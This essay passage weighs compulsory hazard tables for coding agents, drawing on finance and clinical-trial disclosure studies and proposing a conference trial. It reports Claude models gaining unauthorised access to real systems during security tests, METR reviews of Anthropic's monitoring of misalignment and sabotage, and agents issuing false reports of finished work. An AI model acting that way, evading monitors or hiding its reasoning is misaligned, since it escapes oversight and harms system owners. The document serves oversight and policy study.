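Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues at NVIDIA and Lakera argue in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) that the usual severity scores for software flaws are no longer enough for agents, because a small flaw in one component can grow as it passes through the others. They used other AI models to attack a complete agent and recorded each run from start to finish. They published more than 10,000 of these records for one of NVIDIA's research assistants, so others can trace a failure across components instead of scoring each component alone.

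None of this settles what to do with a finished table when the agent changes. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, address that question with the records a company already has. Suppose the shop wants a stricter gate, a program that scores each command for risk and blocks the worst. Instead of trying it on live orders, the shop replays its old sessions and notes where the new gate would first have acted differently. The chance of harm under the new gate is then a sum of three parts:

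$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm, no difference}) + P(\text{harm before a stop}) + P(\text{harm, agent continues})$$

If the new gate would have changed nothing in a recorded session, the recorded outcome still applies. If it would have ended the session, only the harm before that point counts. If it would have refused a command and let the agent try something else, the outcome can't be determined from the record, because the agent never received that refusal.

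Zhao and colleagues give an example in which four commands have risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate that stops anything above 0.94 would end the session at the third command, which would prevent a harm at the fourth but not one at the second. If a log records only that harm occurred, we can't tell these cases apart, however many sessions it covers. In their experiments, leaving out the time of the harm raised the highest harm rate they had to allow for by up to two and a half times.

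They also tested two gates that let the agent try again after a refusal. A log of 7,200 sessions wasn't enough to decide whether either gate was safe enough. The researchers then restored saved copies of the test environment at the points where a gate would have refused a command, and let the agent continue. For both gates, this led to the same decision as a live test and used half as many calls to the agent, not counting those that had produced the log.

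A new model is harder to assess than a new gate. The shop can run the new model on the old inputs and keep the old results wherever it acts as the old model did. Every session where it acts differently needs a rerun or a cautious estimate. The method also assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent doesn't know about the new gate. When the researchers told the agent about the gate, their predictions no longer matched the live results.

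A developer has to plan the re-rating of a hazard table before the agent goes into service, by recording when harm happens and saving states to restart from. The replay can then update the likelihood in an existing row, but it can't add a row, because the log includes only the kinds of harm it was set up to record.

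## What compulsory risk disclosure has done in finance and medicine

No machine learning conference requires a hazard table, so nobody has measured whether one would make papers more specific. Similar requirements have existed elsewhere for years. American companies must describe their risks in free text, sponsors of drug trials must enter harms in fixed fields, and some biology journals ask authors to complete a checklist.

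### Risk factors in annual reports

In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, told companies to describe in their annual reports "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky". Before then, companies had to write such a section only when preparing to offer shares to the public. The rule requires a description in words but no figures.

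The SEC also told companies not to list risks that could apply to anyone, and its staff sometimes object when companies do. Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, had warned that market conditions could affect the value of its pension assets. An SEC reviewer replied that it was not clear why this risk would be "unique to you and your business".

The rule led companies to disclose some real information. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) found that riskier companies listed more risk factors and companies gave more space to the kinds of risk they actually faced.

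### Counting names and figures

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured how specific these sections are. Their program counts the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates. It then divides by the length of the section, leaving out filler words such as "the" and "of":

$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{\text{names, percentages, sums of money, times and dates}}{\text{all words except fillers}}$$

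The invented sentence "The shop stores 40% of its orders with Amazon in Ohio" would score 0.5, because three of the six words left after removing fillers are names or figures (40%, Amazon and Ohio). The average risk section scored 0.054, or about one name or figure in every 19 non-filler words.

The sentence about Ohio doesn't describe anything that could go wrong. "Our coding agent can delete every unfilled order, and we keep no backup" does, but it scores zero, although it would earn several points on the eight-field score. The program detects whether a text could belong to any company, the problem the SEC complained about, but not whether the text describes a hazard.

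To check the measure, Hope and colleagues had accounting students rate 95 risk sections on a five-point scale. The students' ratings correlated moderately with the program's, at 0.51. That figure may slightly overstate how well the program measures specificity, because the instructions taught the students to look for what the program counts. They showed a sentence becoming more specific as it gained names like Microsoft and then a percentage.

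### What readers did with specific text

The main analysis by Hope and colleagues covers 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. They measured how far each company's share price moved, up or down, in the three days around the report, after adjusting for market movement. The average was 4%. When specificity was one standard deviation higher, the price moved only 0.08 percentage points more. Trading volume was about 2% higher, though the evidence for that is weaker.

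The effect probably doesn't arise only because some companies always attract more attention. When the researchers matched each company's 2006 score with its reports from 2001 to 2004, before the rule, they found no relation. Figures and dates accounted for most of the effect, and names for little. The effect appeared only among companies that spent nothing on research and development. Companies with large research budgets wrote less specifically, presumably to avoid giving competitors useful information.

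The results on analysts are more useful than those on share prices, because a share price can move without anyone understanding the risk better. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley forecast a share's price in a year's time and add an optimistic and a pessimistic case. If they understand how risky a company is, their main forecast should be less accurate when the gap between the two cases is wide. In 627 forecasts, this held for companies whose risk sections were in the most specific fifth, but there was no clear relation for those in the least specific fifth.

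That is decent evidence that specific text helps expert readers judge the size of a risk. It isn't proof, because companies choose how specifically to write, and those that are easy to describe may also be easy to forecast.

Specific risk disclosures can also reassure people. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports experiments in which more detail about a risk's causes made people more willing to invest, while more detail about its consequences made them less willing. A machine learning paper that carefully describes the source of a hazard but omits its effects might leave readers less worried than they should be.

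Companies' risk sections have become less informative. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) compared 2006–2008 with 2009–2014. Share, option and bond prices reacted significantly less to unexpected disclosures in the later period, and the disclosures were more weakly linked to the company's future risk of bankruptcy. The decline came from newly added risk factors, not from text that companies repeat every year.

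Hope and colleagues compared specific reports with vague ones, while Beatty and colleagues compared periods, so both findings can be true. Specific reports could still be better than vague ones even as the average report gets worse. Hope and colleagues themselves saw risk sections growing faster than the number of names and figures in them.

### Why companies keep writing boilerplate

A 1995 American law protects companies from some lawsuits over their forecasts if the forecasts come with "meaningful" warnings. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that the compulsory risk section may count as such a warning. A company's lawyers therefore have to consider both judges and investors, who want different things from the section.

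*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) draws on more than 500 court opinions and on the SEC's letters to companies. Judges were less likely to find a risk section inadequate if it was long and unspecific. The SEC's reviewers were less likely to question one that used the same wording as others in the industry. One judge accepted Motorola's risk factors partly because they ran to more than eight pages. Another accepted a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to wording an appeals court had already approved.

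Judges who found fault with risk disclosures most often cited a missing risk. Broad wording is a good defence against that, though not a perfect one. In 2015, investors sued the furniture retailer Wayfair for discussing competition without naming its competitor Overstock.

These are correlations, and the court cases cover only companies that were sued. But they suggest that checking can make disclosure worse. The official guidance calls for short, specific text, yet a checker without a list of a company's real risks will tend to compare its text with other companies' text. A conference reviewer who has read a hundred impact statements could easily do the same.

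### The same drug trials in two places

In medicine, disclosure on a fixed form can be compared almost directly with disclosure in free text. A 2007 American law requires the results of many trials of approved drugs and devices to appear on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of the trial's completion. Researchers enter the results in tables with fixed fields. Many researchers also publish a journal article, in which they decide what to include.

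Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov and Published in Journals*, compared the registry and journal accounts of 202 randomised drug trials. They counted the reporting of serious adverse events (such as deaths and hospital stays) as complete if it gave the number in each treatment group. They applied similar tests to the other categories of results.

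| Complete information on | ClinicalTrials.gov | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |
| Adverse events | 73% | 45% |
| Whether the drug worked | 79% | 69% |
| How many patients joined, left and were counted | 64% | 48% |

The register had more information about serious harm in 73 pairs and less in one. Both accounts in a pair describe the same patients and the same drug, so differences between trials can't explain the gap.

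The gap was widest for serious harm and narrowest for whether the drug worked, as one would expect if researchers leave out less welcome results when they can choose what to report. Twenty-nine articles, but no register entries, reported only the adverse events that differed significantly between the groups.

The two accounts differ in format, but the law also requires reporting to the register. That law applies to trials conducted in the United States, however, and 50 of the 202 trials had no American site. Only three register entries lacked complete numbers on serious harm, so at least 47 of those 50 had them. Legal duty is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the register entries are so complete, unless sponsors who post results voluntarily are unusually careful.

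Staff checks are harder to rule out as an explanation. The register's staff review every entry before it goes online and can ask for corrections. Journals have peer reviewers, but the articles for more than a third of these trials lacked full numbers on serious harm. The fields probably made the staff's job easier, since an empty one is easy to spot. Riveros and colleagues can't separate the effect of the fields from that of the staff checks.

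The fields also affected what people left out. About 65% of the articles reported how many patients the researchers had assessed before choosing participants, compared with 1% of the register entries. By default, the register lists only those non-serious events that affect more than 5% of patients, and 174 of the 202 entries listed only the common ones. A hazard table could lead to similar omissions. The published Codex table had no column for who is affected, and later tables will probably omit it too.

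The 99% also covers only trials whose sponsors had posted results. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* followed 12,240 cancer trials, some of which the law may not have covered, and found results on the register for 39%. Still, the register had results that readers could not have found elsewhere, since Riveros and colleagues found no journal article for half of the posted trials they checked.

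### One checklist that nobody checked

Animal researchers have a 38-item checklist called ARRIVE, which covers how they designed and ran an experiment. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested it at the journal *PLOS ONE*. For a randomly chosen half of 1,689 submissions, the journal asked authors to complete the checklist and give the page where their paper covered each item. If no checklist arrived, staff asked once more and then let the paper proceed. Neither authors nor reviewers knew about the experiment.

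The journal accepted 672 of the papers, and trained assessors read them without knowing which group each paper was in. In the checklist group, 301 of the 332 accepted papers had a completed form, but no paper in either group covered every relevant item. The median paper covered 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group, compared with 37% in the other group.

Only one of the 38 items clearly improved. The share of papers describing how the animals lived, including their food, temperature and hours of light, rose from 52% to 74%. Authors already have this information and lose nothing by including it, but it's less comfortable to admit that whoever measured the results knew which animals had received the drug.

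Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect large improvements, so it may have missed some small ones. It did show that people will fill in a form about their paper while changing little in the paper itself. The staff never compared the forms with the papers. The request to fill in the form increased the median time papers spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

### One that editors took seriously

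In May 2013, the *Nature* journals began requiring a checklist from authors in the life sciences. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers from before and after the change, with papers on similar topics in other journals as a control. The main test was whether animal studies covered four safeguards against bias: randomisation, blinding (hiding which animals had which treatment from the person measuring the results), a calculation of how many animals the study needs, and a report of any animals left out of the results.

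No *Nature* paper out of 203 covered all four before the change, and 31 of 189 did afterwards. In the other journals, the number was one of 164 before and one of 189 after. Hair and colleagues looked at the same four safeguards, so the two checklists can be set side by side:

| Share of papers that address | *PLOS ONE*, no request | *PLOS ONE*, checklist requested | *Nature* journals, before | *Nature* journals, after |
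|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 29% | 42% | 10% | 68% |
| Blinding | 19% | 19% | 6% | 63% |
| Number of animals needed | 4% | 8% | 4% | 64% |
| Animals left out | 13% | 14% | 14% | 31% |
| All four | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0% | 16% |

The two studies scored papers slightly differently, so changes in the scores are easier to compare than the scores themselves. The *Nature* journals improved more on every measure.

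Authors mostly satisfied the *Nature* checklist by stating that they had not taken a precaution. Under the checklist, 63% of the papers addressed blinding, but only 23% reported that anyone had been blinded. These disclosures are still useful, because a reader who learns that a study wasn't blinded can discount its results. A statement that nobody has tested a safeguard would be similarly useful in a paper on a coding agent.

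Editors' involvement most likely explains the difference. Hair and colleagues describe the *Nature* policy as an organisation-wide effort with substantial editorial involvement. The timing may also have helped, because authors received the checklist while revising, when they were close to acceptance and had good reason to please an editor. The checklist was also shorter, with ten items.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the *PLOS ONE* request failed. The *Nature* study wasn't randomised, and its researchers never saw the completed forms, so they can't tell how strictly the editors enforced them. But Hair and colleagues also cite more direct support for checking, from a randomised trial by Cobo and colleagues in which checking papers against reporting guidelines during peer review improved the final versions.

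Encouragement alone seems to achieve little. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* uses a program to score papers on similar safeguards. *Nature*'s average score rose by nearly two points in the few years around its campaign, while the average for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published several reports calling for more rigour, rose from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

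Checking is slow, however. In the *Nature* study, 35 trained assessors took 17 months to score 879 papers, and on one statistical question they agreed no more often than they would have by chance. *PLOS ONE*, by comparison, receives about 44,000 submissions a year. A form meant for editors to check has to be short and ask questions with clear answers.

### Fields, compulsion and checking

None of these cases changes only one thing at a time, but they combine the three ingredients differently:

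| Case | Fixed fields? | Compulsory? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors in annual reports | No | Yes | SEC staff and judges, sometimes |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Yes, for the numbers themselves | Yes, for many trials | Staff, before publication |
| ARRIVE at *PLOS ONE* | Yes, for page numbers | In name only | No |
| *Nature* checklist | Yes, for what authors did and where they reported it | Yes | Editors, though nobody knows how strictly |

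Requiring disclosure gets people to write something. In finance it produced a risk section in every annual report and some real information, but it didn't keep the text specific. In the *Nature* journals, checking probably accounted for most of the improvement, since *PLOS ONE* also had a form and saw almost no improvement.

The fields on ClinicalTrials.gov probably deserve more of the credit there, because they hold the information itself. An author can't complete the field for serious adverse events without giving a number. On the ARRIVE form, authors only had to say where the information was, as they do on the EMNLP checklist when they answer "yes", and the page they cite may contain nothing useful. A hazard table is closer to ClinicalTrials.gov, because it also holds the information itself.

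The comparison with medicine fails because trial registers record harms that have already happened, while the hazards in a machine learning paper are mostly forecasts. Someone has counted a trial's harms by the time researchers post its results, so the register's staff can ask for a missing number and expect to get it. Nobody can look up how many hazards a coding agent has, so a checker who sees three well-filled rows can't tell that a fourth is missing. Risk factors in annual reports are also forecasts, and compulsory disclosure has a much less encouraging record there than in medicine.

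Some cells in a hazard table do record facts. The shop's engineers can find out which databases the agent's password opens, whether the backup works, and how many test runs ended in a deletion. A reviewer could ask for these facts much as the register's staff ask for a missing count. The likelihood of a deletion at another company, with different passwords and habits, is still a forecast, and requiring a number for it may lead people to invent one.

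## The case for and against requiring hazard tables for coding agents

Nobody seems to have drafted a rule that would make people publish hazard tables for coding agents, and the arguments about one depend heavily on its details. A rule that covered every student prototype would be hard to defend, while one that covered only the largest companies would miss nearly all papers. The version examined here has separate duties for papers and products:

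| | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | The authors | The company that releases the agent |
| Which systems | Agents that run commands or change files, if the authors release the code or ran the agent outside a sandbox | Any such agent that people can buy or download |
| Which fields | The eight fields of the specificity score for each hazard, plus the setting, the model's name and the date | The same, with a measured likelihood for lost data and leaked secrets |
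| Who checks | A reviewer with engineering experience, before acceptance | An outside evaluator who sees the private version too |
| When to update | With the final paper and each new release of the code | When the model, tools or default permissions change, and within 30 days of an incident that no row covers |

Researchers would be allowed to write "not measured" under likelihood, because many would otherwise invent a number. They would have to fill in the source, since anyone who has built an agent can look up which files, passwords and services it can reach by default.

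Authors would first enter the hazards they know of and then see five common ones: lost data, leaked secrets, hidden instructions, unexpected bills and false reports of finished work. An author who thinks one of these can't happen would have to give a reason. The list would come second because the researchers who tested the REAL ML worksheet stuck too closely to a list of examples when they saw it before writing their own.

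Many research agents are scaffolds around a model that a company sells. Their hazard tables would describe the scaffold's permissions and safeguards, and refer to the company's documents for the model.

### Four premises

The argument for the rule has four premises:

1. Authors who write free text leave out information that users need.
2. Authors supply that information when a form has a field for it.
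3. Their entries are accurate enough to rely on.
4. Somebody acts on them.

The premise about free text has the best evidence. All six coding-agent papers scored earlier left out likelihood, severity and who is affected, and the larger studies of impact statements contain no evidence against the premise.

Authors would probably be more likely to fill in the fields if someone checked them. Sponsors of drug trials almost always gave complete figures on serious harm in the register, where staff check the entries. EMNLP did not check answers to its risk question, and many authors gave neither a section number nor a reason.

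Much less is known about accuracy. Mistakes get into even those documents that companies prepare far more carefully than most authors fill in a conference form. Anthropic, the company behind Claude Code, relied partly on a survey about the use of its models when it assessed catastrophic risk in February 2026. The evaluation group METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing response as a negative answer, an error that readers could not have noticed from the summary alone.

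Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra is mainly concerned with AI systems that might try to escape human control, and nobody has a settled way to measure that risk. Accidents with coding agents are easier to study because researchers can rebuild an incident and count the deletions, but two reconstructions of the same incident sometimes gave different results.

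The premise that somebody will act on a disclosed hazard has the least support. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents happened even though the company had described both tendencies in the models in earlier system cards.

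The trigger was more specific than anything in that description. An outside company had misconfigured the test environment, which was connected to the open internet. A general remark about a model's behaviour wouldn't prompt anyone to check that connection. A hazard table row listing "the test environment turns out to have internet access" as a trigger might have, though such a row is much easier to write after the event.

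Authors, as well as readers, could act on a hazard table. An engineer who has to list what the agent's password gives access to may decide to restrict that access before submitting the paper. If hazard tables influenced projects as Stanford's early ethics review seems to have done, requiring them could be worthwhile even if few users read them.

Requiring hazard tables could give readers more wrong information and no more correct information if the entries are less accurate than free text, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose half of all free-text statements name the source of a hazard, as three of the six coding-agent papers did, and 90% of those are right. Readers then get a correct source from 45% of papers and a wrong one from 5%. If 90% of required tables named a source but only half of those were right, readers would still get a correct source from 45% of papers, but they would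 get a wrong one from another 45%. A conference that counted only filled fields would record this as an improvement.

### Copied rows and unknown settings

Authors would surely copy hazard tables from one another, as others have done with model cards and statements on AI tools. Researchers who build coding agents have no obvious reason to behave better, and a language model can now write a plausible table in seconds.

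Some cells are harder to copy than others, though. "Users may lose data" applies to every agent, but a reviewer can check "The password opens the orders database" against the agent's configuration file. A conference could require authors to support each factual cell with a file, a command or a test log. Authors could still write boilerplate in the trigger and effect columns, but a user who knows the source of a hazard can often remove it without knowing its trigger or effect.

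A legal duty may also lead a company to write a second, weaker document. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic who works on AI safety, complained that the company had added a "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its voluntary safety policy and had no binding provisions on its internal use of models. Chief executive Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both may be right, since the risk of fines gives a company good reason to limit what it commits to.

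Another fair objection is that authors can't know where people will run their agent. The rebuilt incidents support this objection, since circumstances affected the rate of harm far more than the choice of model did. But authors can describe a condition without predicting how many users will meet it. "If your tests write to the live database, the agent will wipe it in about half of sessions" is useful to a company because it can check whether its tests do that. Estimating a likelihood for all users would require a survey of their settings, so the rule requires only a likelihood in a stated setting.

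### Attackers, lawyers and small teams

Details in a hazard table can help attackers. If a company reveals that its filter misses instructions hidden in image captions, for example, somebody will try image captions. Most rows carry little of this risk. Attackers already hide instructions in bug reports on GitHub, so they would learn nothing from a row stating that an agent reads hidden text, but many users would learn something.

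For the remaining details, the company could give the checker a private version and mark every redaction in the public one. Anthropic did roughly this with its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers the scope of the redactions, the stated reasons for them, how they balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. It finds the redactions fairly small and on balance justified.

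However, some of those redactions protected commercial secrets rather than keeping information from attackers. A rule would need to treat these two reasons differently, or a company could withhold an embarrassing failure rate by calling it a commercial secret.

Lawyers would probably object most to the likelihood field. Suppose a company sells a shop an agent whose hazard table lists data deletion in "6 of 200 trial runs". If the agent then deletes the shop's orders and the shop sues, that entry proves the company knew about the hazard, but also that it warned its customers. Concealing a known danger can create legal trouble too.

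The annual reports suggest that fear of lawsuits would make companies more likely to write vaguely than to say nothing, since judges were less likely to fault long, unspecific risk sections. A rule could reduce this temptation by protecting entries made honestly and on reasonable grounds. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, makes such an exception to its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Nobody knows how much this protection would change what companies write in a hazard table.

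How much work a hazard table takes a small team depends on the field being filled in. Looking up an agent's default permissions should take an afternoon at most. Wang, Alam and colleagues could rerun their incidents with little effort once they had built the test environments, but a group with an unusual agent might need weeks to build its own, so only companies would have to measure likelihood. A company with three employees would still struggle, and it might make sense to exempt it until its agent has a certain number of users.

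The rule might create more work for conferences than for authors, because checking papers is slow, as the study of the *Nature* checklist showed. Reviewers would have much less to do if they checked only the source and the safeguards, and only in papers the conference was about to accept.

### A full table can mislead

Anthropic runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to block help with making biological weapons. The classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million chats in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A hazard table from that period would probably have listed the classifiers as a safeguard, and few readers would have suspected that they didn't cover everybody.

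A strict check field, requiring Anthropic to state when it last tested the classifiers and on whose chats, might have exposed the gap sooner. But a company can fill in that field incorrectly, and no field can reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of. The five standard rows would help somewhat. A list of specific things the authors did not examine would also help, but a general warning that the table may be incomplete would not, because it applies to every table.

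The reply to this objection is weaker than the replies to the others. A hazard table can't certify that an agent is safe, so anyone who wants one for that purpose should oppose the rule. A table might still help a shop that wants to know which password to restrict.

### What the law already requires

Three US states have passed laws on the risks of the most powerful AI models, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice, but all four concern much larger disasters than a shop losing its orders.

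| Law or code | What developers must produce | Fields for each hazard? | Academic papers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A framework for the company, a report on each new model and summaries of risk assessments | No | No duty on papers |
| New York, RAISE Act | A published safety plan, transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours | No | Exempts academic research |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Documents similar to the other two states', plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Similar to the other two states | Audits apply only to large developers |
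| EU, safety chapter of the code of practice | A framework, and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office | In part: probability and severity for each systemic risk | EU law excludes models made solely for research |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins says a developer's framework must describe how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and its public reports must summarise what a model can do, the results of risk assessments and the safeguards. The framework covers the company's procedures, not the results for one agent that a hazard table would contain. The public reports come closer to a table, but a company can summarise an assessment as "low risk" without giving a trigger or a failure rate.

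The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A coding agent that destroyed the orders of a thousand small shops might not meet that threshold. The bill also acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that this may require more legislation. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the approach "very light-touch".

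New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. This definition excludes a university group that builds a scaffold around somebody else's model and a start-up that sells such a scaffold. The Act also has an academic exemption, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

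New York's extra duties for large developers apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as California's do. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company above the threshold, so the fine alone won't persuade companies to write down something embarrassing.

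New York also dropped an earlier plan for third-party audits, but Illinois adopted a law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It is the first state to do so, according to the same law firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could make hazard tables much more reliable, but can only check the claims a company has made. If those claims are all about procedures, a company could pass its audit without having measured how often its agent deletes data.

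The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest of the four to requiring a hazard table. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable general-purpose models, signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may present the result as a matrix like the one Khlaaf and colleagues used for Codex. Every signatory must consider certain risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Accidental deletion of a customer's files isn't one of them, and companies send the full report to the AI Office, not to the customer.

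So none of the four would make a hazard table for an ordinary coding agent redundant, but they could make one cheaper for large companies, which already have to assess risks and report serious incidents.

### An outside check on 186 pages

Anthropic's August 2026 report on catastrophic risk is far more detailed than a two-sentence checklist answer. It has 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and it raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show that the misalignment section contains eight numbered claims, an assessment for each pathway to harm, a list of limitations and a long appendix on how the company monitors its models' work.

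METR's evaluators read the internal version of that section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

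In a hazard table, this disagreement would be about the difference between the rating before safeguards and the rating after them. A reviewer could accept a low final rating and still reject the claim that monitoring had lowered it. The distinction is important because models keep getting more capable, and safeguards will have to keep the risk low once limited ability no longer does.

The public version was also too reassuring about Anthropic's monitoring, because it left out examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold these examples, since a list of things its monitors miss could help someone evade them. But public readers could not have known that the missing examples made the monitoring look worse. A checker who sees a private hazard table should at least state whether the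 hidden parts make the agent look better or worse.

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, with differing access:

| Review | What METR saw | Did METR agree that the risk was low or very low? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | The full report, other internal material and interviews | Yes | The model might be able to hide simple misaligned reasoning |
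| May 2026, automated research | The report and some private material | Yes, but because of later evidence | The survey was weak evidence |
| October 2026, misalignment | Only the internal report | Yes, as a best guess | The methods might miss a higher risk |
| November 2026, automated research | The internal report and extensive private data | Yes | The models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

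METR agreed with Anthropic's general conclusion all four times, and each time found a weakness in the case for it. The agreement could mean that the risk was low, though a sceptic might reply that a company is unlikely to invite an evaluator who would disagree.

Checking also improved at least one of the documents. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the original issues, though some of the remaining ones were new. This is encouraging for the proposal, but the review took several rounds of drafts, written questions and interviews, which no conference could do for every paper.

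Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The point about authority is hard to dispute, because Anthropic had the right to veto the October 2026 review, though it did not veto the review or redact anything. The charge that METR's ties make it useless fits less well with the reviews, since a compliant evaluator would be unlikely to have called the report far from adequate.

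Redactions were a bigger problem in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on much more private data than the October review did. In a related report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company's stated reason was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers could see METR's conclusions but had to take most of the evidence on trust.

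Few coding-agent companies have such secrets in their list of default permissions. The rule for hazard tables could therefore let the evaluator publish them without the company's consent, except for agreed security details. It would also be better if a regulator or an insurer chose the evaluator.

### A trial at a conference

A conference could test the proposal before adopting it. NeurIPS has already run an experiment on its own reviewing, so organisers could manage a trial of two forms. The conference would randomly assign each research group with a coding-agent submission to write either a page of free text or a hazard table of the same length. All groups would get the same advice and deadline. Assigning whole groups instead of single papers would prevent a lab from filling in a table for one paper and reusing the answers as free text in another.

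A reviewer would compare half of the disclosures in each format, again chosen at random, with the code and send back anything wrong or missing. Riveros and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fields or the staff checks made the drug register's entries complete, because the register introduced both together. Reviewing only half of the disclosures would make it possible to measure the two effects separately.

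To judge the disclosures' accuracy, the organisers need to know what each agent can do. One team of engineers would install the agents without seeing the disclosures, record what each one can reach and try to make it fail. Another team would compare the disclosures with those findings. An assistant would first rewrite every disclosure as a plain list of claims, so that the second team couldn't tell which ones had been tables.

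The engineers would score specificity with the eight fields and then calculate two more figures:

$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{\text{correct claims}}{\text{claims the engineers could check}}$$

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{\text{hazards that both the engineers and the authors listed}}{\text{hazards that the engineers found}}$$

Suppose the engineers find ten hazards in an agent. A free-text statement that correctly describes three of them and makes no other claims has an accuracy of 100% and a coverage of 30%. A table that correctly describes six of them and makes two false claims has an accuracy of 75% and a coverage of 60%. Most users would probably prefer the table if the two mistakes led only to unnecessary precautions, but not if one of them was a false claim that the backup works.

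If 50% of papers using free text gave a correct source and 70% of those using tables did, the trial would need about 95 papers in each format for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning whole research groups to a format would raise that number a little. A conference with too few coding-agent papers could run the trial for two years.

Later incidents are harder to use, partly because they are easy to miss. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' test runs and found three cases of unauthorised access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth, found in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic noticed those records while collecting material for METR, then extended its search to about 481 million records. Conference organisers would have no such records for other people's agents and would have to rely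 on public complaints and voluntary reports from users.

Serious incidents would also be rare. If one agent in 20 had a reported incident within two years, a trial with 190 papers would yield about ten, far too few to compare the formats. Tables might even appear to cause incidents, because a user who has read about a hazard is more likely to recognise and report it. The organisers could instead check whether the paper for each agent with a reported incident had disclosed the hazard behind it. Even ten cases would be a useful test of the engineers' list, which may have gaps.

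None of this would show whether users act on what they read. The experiment suggested earlier, which counts how many developers restrict an agent's password, could test that using this trial's disclosures, including the inaccurate ones.

The organisers should announce in advance what result would count against the proposal. The clearest would be if tables had more fields filled in than free text but covered no more of the hazards the engineers found, especially if more of the tables' claims were false. The conference should then drop the idea. If checked free text did as well as checked tables, the conference should spend its money on reviewers and keep the form as it is.
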